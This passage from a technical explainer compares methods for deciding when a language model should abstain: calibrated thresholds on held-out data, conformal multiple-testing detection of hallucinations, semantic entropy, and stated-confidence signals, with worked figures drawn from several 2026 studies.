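When *c* is 1, it is best to answer half of the questions. When *c* is 3, only the answers in the top bin are worth giving. When *c* is 9, giving even those answers loses 300, although their average stated probability is 0.90.

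Raising the consistency threshold can lower the error rate only so far, because false answers that the model gives every time pass even the strictest threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports such a limit for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. Using entropy scores, the researchers could not bring the error rate down to 15% unless the model refused nearly every question. When they tuned the threshold for a stricter target, the error rate on new questions stayed well above that target. Adding a probe on the model's hidden states lowered the minimum error rate.

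Phillips and colleagues therefore average the gap between the target and achieved error rates over targets from 5% to 30%. This measure is more useful than the ECE for someone who has to meet a target, because the ECE also counts errors at probabilities that never affect a decision.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

If a method ranks answers well but its probabilities are poorly calibrated, the user can ignore the probabilities and choose a cut-off on the score. The Gaussian process classifier had this problem on PopQA, so a cut-off would suit it there. The simplest way to choose one is to sort held-out labelled answers by score and take the loosest cut-off at which the observed error rate meets the target. This tends to select cut-offs that met the target by luck, so the error rate on new questions can easily exceed the target.

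*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. Suppose a cut-off accepts 200 held-out answers and 10 of them are false. The observed error rate is 5%, but the exact 95% upper bound is about 8.3%, so the cut-off meets a target of 10% but not one of 5%. Strict targets need many labels. Even if none of the accepted answers is false, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 59 of them, and certifying at most 1% takes 299.

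The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the held-out ones. The proof also requires fixing a list of *K* cut-offs in advance and testing each with an allowed failure probability of *δ*/*K*, so that the chance of any bound failing is at most *δ*. In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou instead tested every cut-off at the full *δ* and kept the loosest one that passed, a procedure the proof does not cover.

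They ranked answers by semantic entropy over ten samples. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The last column is calculated from these averages with *b* = 1 and *c* = 9.

| Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate of given answers | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 0.42 |
| 10% | 93.7% | 9.0% | 0.09 |
| none | 100% | 11.5% | −0.15 |

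Both targets were met on average, but the looser one loses most of the gain. About a quarter of the extra answers it allows are false, far more than the 10% at which an answer breaks even. A target for the average error rate is therefore different from a limit on each answer's chance of being false. A user who knows *b* and *c* can instead choose the cut-off with the highest total gain on the held-out data, then use fresh questions to estimate its gain.

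Sometimes no cut-off passes, and the method reports that the target is unattainable. This outcome counts as a success under the guarantee, so the error rate can exceed the target in the few cases where a cut-off passes. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the method found a cut-off for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits. The error rate averaged 5.5% in those 14 splits.

### Limiting false alarms

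Conformal methods set a threshold by comparing a new score with scores from a calibration set. The version that Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, describe controls the false-alarm rate, the share of sound questions that the method wrongly flags. It combines several consistency scores, including semantic entropy, word overlap and the continuous count of meanings:

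1. Collect calibration questions that the model answers well. The researchers usually used 1,000, and required at least 18 of 20 sampled answers to match the reference by ROUGE-L.
2. Compute every score for these questions and for the new question, with higher values meaning more uncertainty.
3. For each score, count the *m* calibration questions that score at least as high as the new one. The conformal p-value is (1 + *m*)/(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of calibration questions.
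4. Sort the *K* p-values from smallest to largest. Flag the question if, for any *j*, the *j*th p-value is at most

   [*α* / ((1 + *ε*)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*))] × *j*/*K*.

Here *α* is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and *ε* is a safety margin. If 19 of 1,000 sound questions have an entropy at least as high as the new question's, the p-value is 20/1,001, or about 0.02. A sound question from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, so it rarely gets such a low p-value. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K* makes the test stricter to allow for dependence between the scores, which all use the same sampled answers.

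With five scores, *α* = 0.10 and a negligible *ε*, the limits are 0.009, 0.018, 0.026, 0.035 and 0.044. Suppose the p-values are 0.020, 0.030, 0.032, 0.034 and 0.200. The first three exceed their limits, but the fourth is below its limit, so the method flags the question. Either several moderately unusual scores or one extreme score can therefore lead to a flag.

If the calibration set is large enough, the test guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays at or below *α* with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of set. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), which introduced the test, contrasts this with the usual conformal guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets. With one score, 1,000 calibration questions and no margin, the actual rate would typically be between 8% and 12% for an intended rate of 10%. The margin *ε* protects against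 an unrepresentative calibration set. Smaller sets need a larger margin, which makes the method miss more errors.

The guarantee also assumes that new sound questions resemble the calibration questions. The ranking argument behind the p-values depends on this assumption, although Li, Magesh and Veeravalli say their method needs no assumptions about users' questions. If the calibration set contains short trivia questions and users ask for long explanations, sound answers may vary more in wording, and the method may flag too many of them. Mixing TriviaQA and CoQA in the calibration set changed AUROC by less than 0.003, but the test questions came from the same two datasets.

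The combined test had an average AUROC of 0.894 across all the combinations of model, dataset and labelling method tested, compared with 0.875 for the best single score, the continuous count of meanings, and 0.872 for a simple average of the scores. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combined test detected 86% to 90% of the unsound questions on TriviaQA and 74% to 76% on CoQA, at most 2.4 percentage points more than the best single score.

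These figures look better than they would for individual answers, because the labels that the scores have to predict depend partly on disagreement between answers. A question counts as sound only if at least 18 of its 20 answers are right, so a question with 17 true answers and three false ones counts as unsound.

The method did worse when several of its scores failed. On CoQA with Qwen3-4B, it detected 41% of the unsound questions, compared with 58% for word overlap alone. On GSM8K's math problems, it detected 18% with one model and 44% with another, compared with 33% and 64% for word overlap. For GSM8K, the researchers compared whole written solutions, and comparing only the final answers might have avoided much of the problem.

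A method that limits false alarms can still let many errors through. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of sound questions and correctly flags 75% of unsound ones. If 700 of 1,000 questions are sound, it accepts 630 sound and 75 unsound ones, so 11% of those it accepts are unsound. If only 300 are sound, it accepts 270 sound and 175 unsound ones, and the unsound share rises to 39%. A user who needs to limit errors among the answers given would do better with a bound like Dong and Shinnou's.

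### Computing time after sampling

After the model has written its answers, Hoche and colleagues' Gaussian process method takes 0.66 seconds per question on OKVQA and 1.01 seconds on VizWiz. Kernel language entropy, which uses an entailment model, takes 2.01 and 2.61 seconds. Semantic entropy is almost as fast as the Gaussian process method, so speed is a weak reason to choose between those two.

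Li, Magesh and Veeravalli needed about three days per test to sample the answers and compute the scores, but less than 0.1 seconds to combine the scores. For a set of 10,000 questions, three days is about 26 seconds per question. A user who wants to save time could therefore start by checking whether sampling is necessary.

### Asking the model how confident it is

The alternative that uses the least compute is to ask the model, in a single call, for its answer and how likely that answer is to be right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares this stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers, using three open models that reason at length before answering and 17 tasks, mostly multiple choice. The table gives average AUROCs.

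| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Ranking answers by the model's stated confidence in a single sample worked better than ranking them by agreement between two samples and, outside mathematics, about as well as agreement among five. Averaging stated confidence and agreement over two samples worked better than agreement among eight. When a model reasons at length and each sample takes a lot of compute, two samples with stated confidences are therefore a better use of calls than eight without them.

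A good ranking may still leave the user with few thresholds to choose from. In Sun and colleagues' study of yes-or-no tasks, stated confidence had a median of only six distinct levels, and 58% of cases typically shared the most common one, so a user could not accept some of those cases and reject others. Combining ten queries per case raised the median to 228 levels but often worsened the ranking for models that were already accurate. Asking for three decimal places did not help and worsened the ranking in all six tests. The share of samples that agree also has few levels, at most ten for ten samples.

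Stated probabilities are often much too high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers. Qwen3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34 in mathematics and 0.47 on other tasks. Training it to state calibrated confidence reduced these to 0.09 and 0.18. A black-box user cannot retrain the model, but can still set a confidence cut-off on held-out data if correct answers tend to get higher stated confidence than wrong ones.

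Stated confidence sometimes ranks answers poorly too. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.554 for Gemma 3 4B, which gave its highest confidence to 97.7% of its answers. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) compared agreement among five samples with the average of five stated confidences, using a model that classifies images of bowel tissue. Agreement had an area under the accuracy-coverage curve of 0.524, compared with 0.426 for stated confidence and 0.400 for random selection. Stated confidence can rank questions less well even after training, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found when comparing it with confidence computed from several sampled answers.

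A single stated confidence is enough if it ranks answers well on labelled questions from the user's own task and the user needs only a coarse cut-off, for example to decide which answers a person should check. If it ranks them poorly or gives too many answers the same value, the next step is to combine it with a second sampled answer. A larger set of samples and a trained classifier are worth using when they increase the gain on held-out questions by more than the price of the extra calls.
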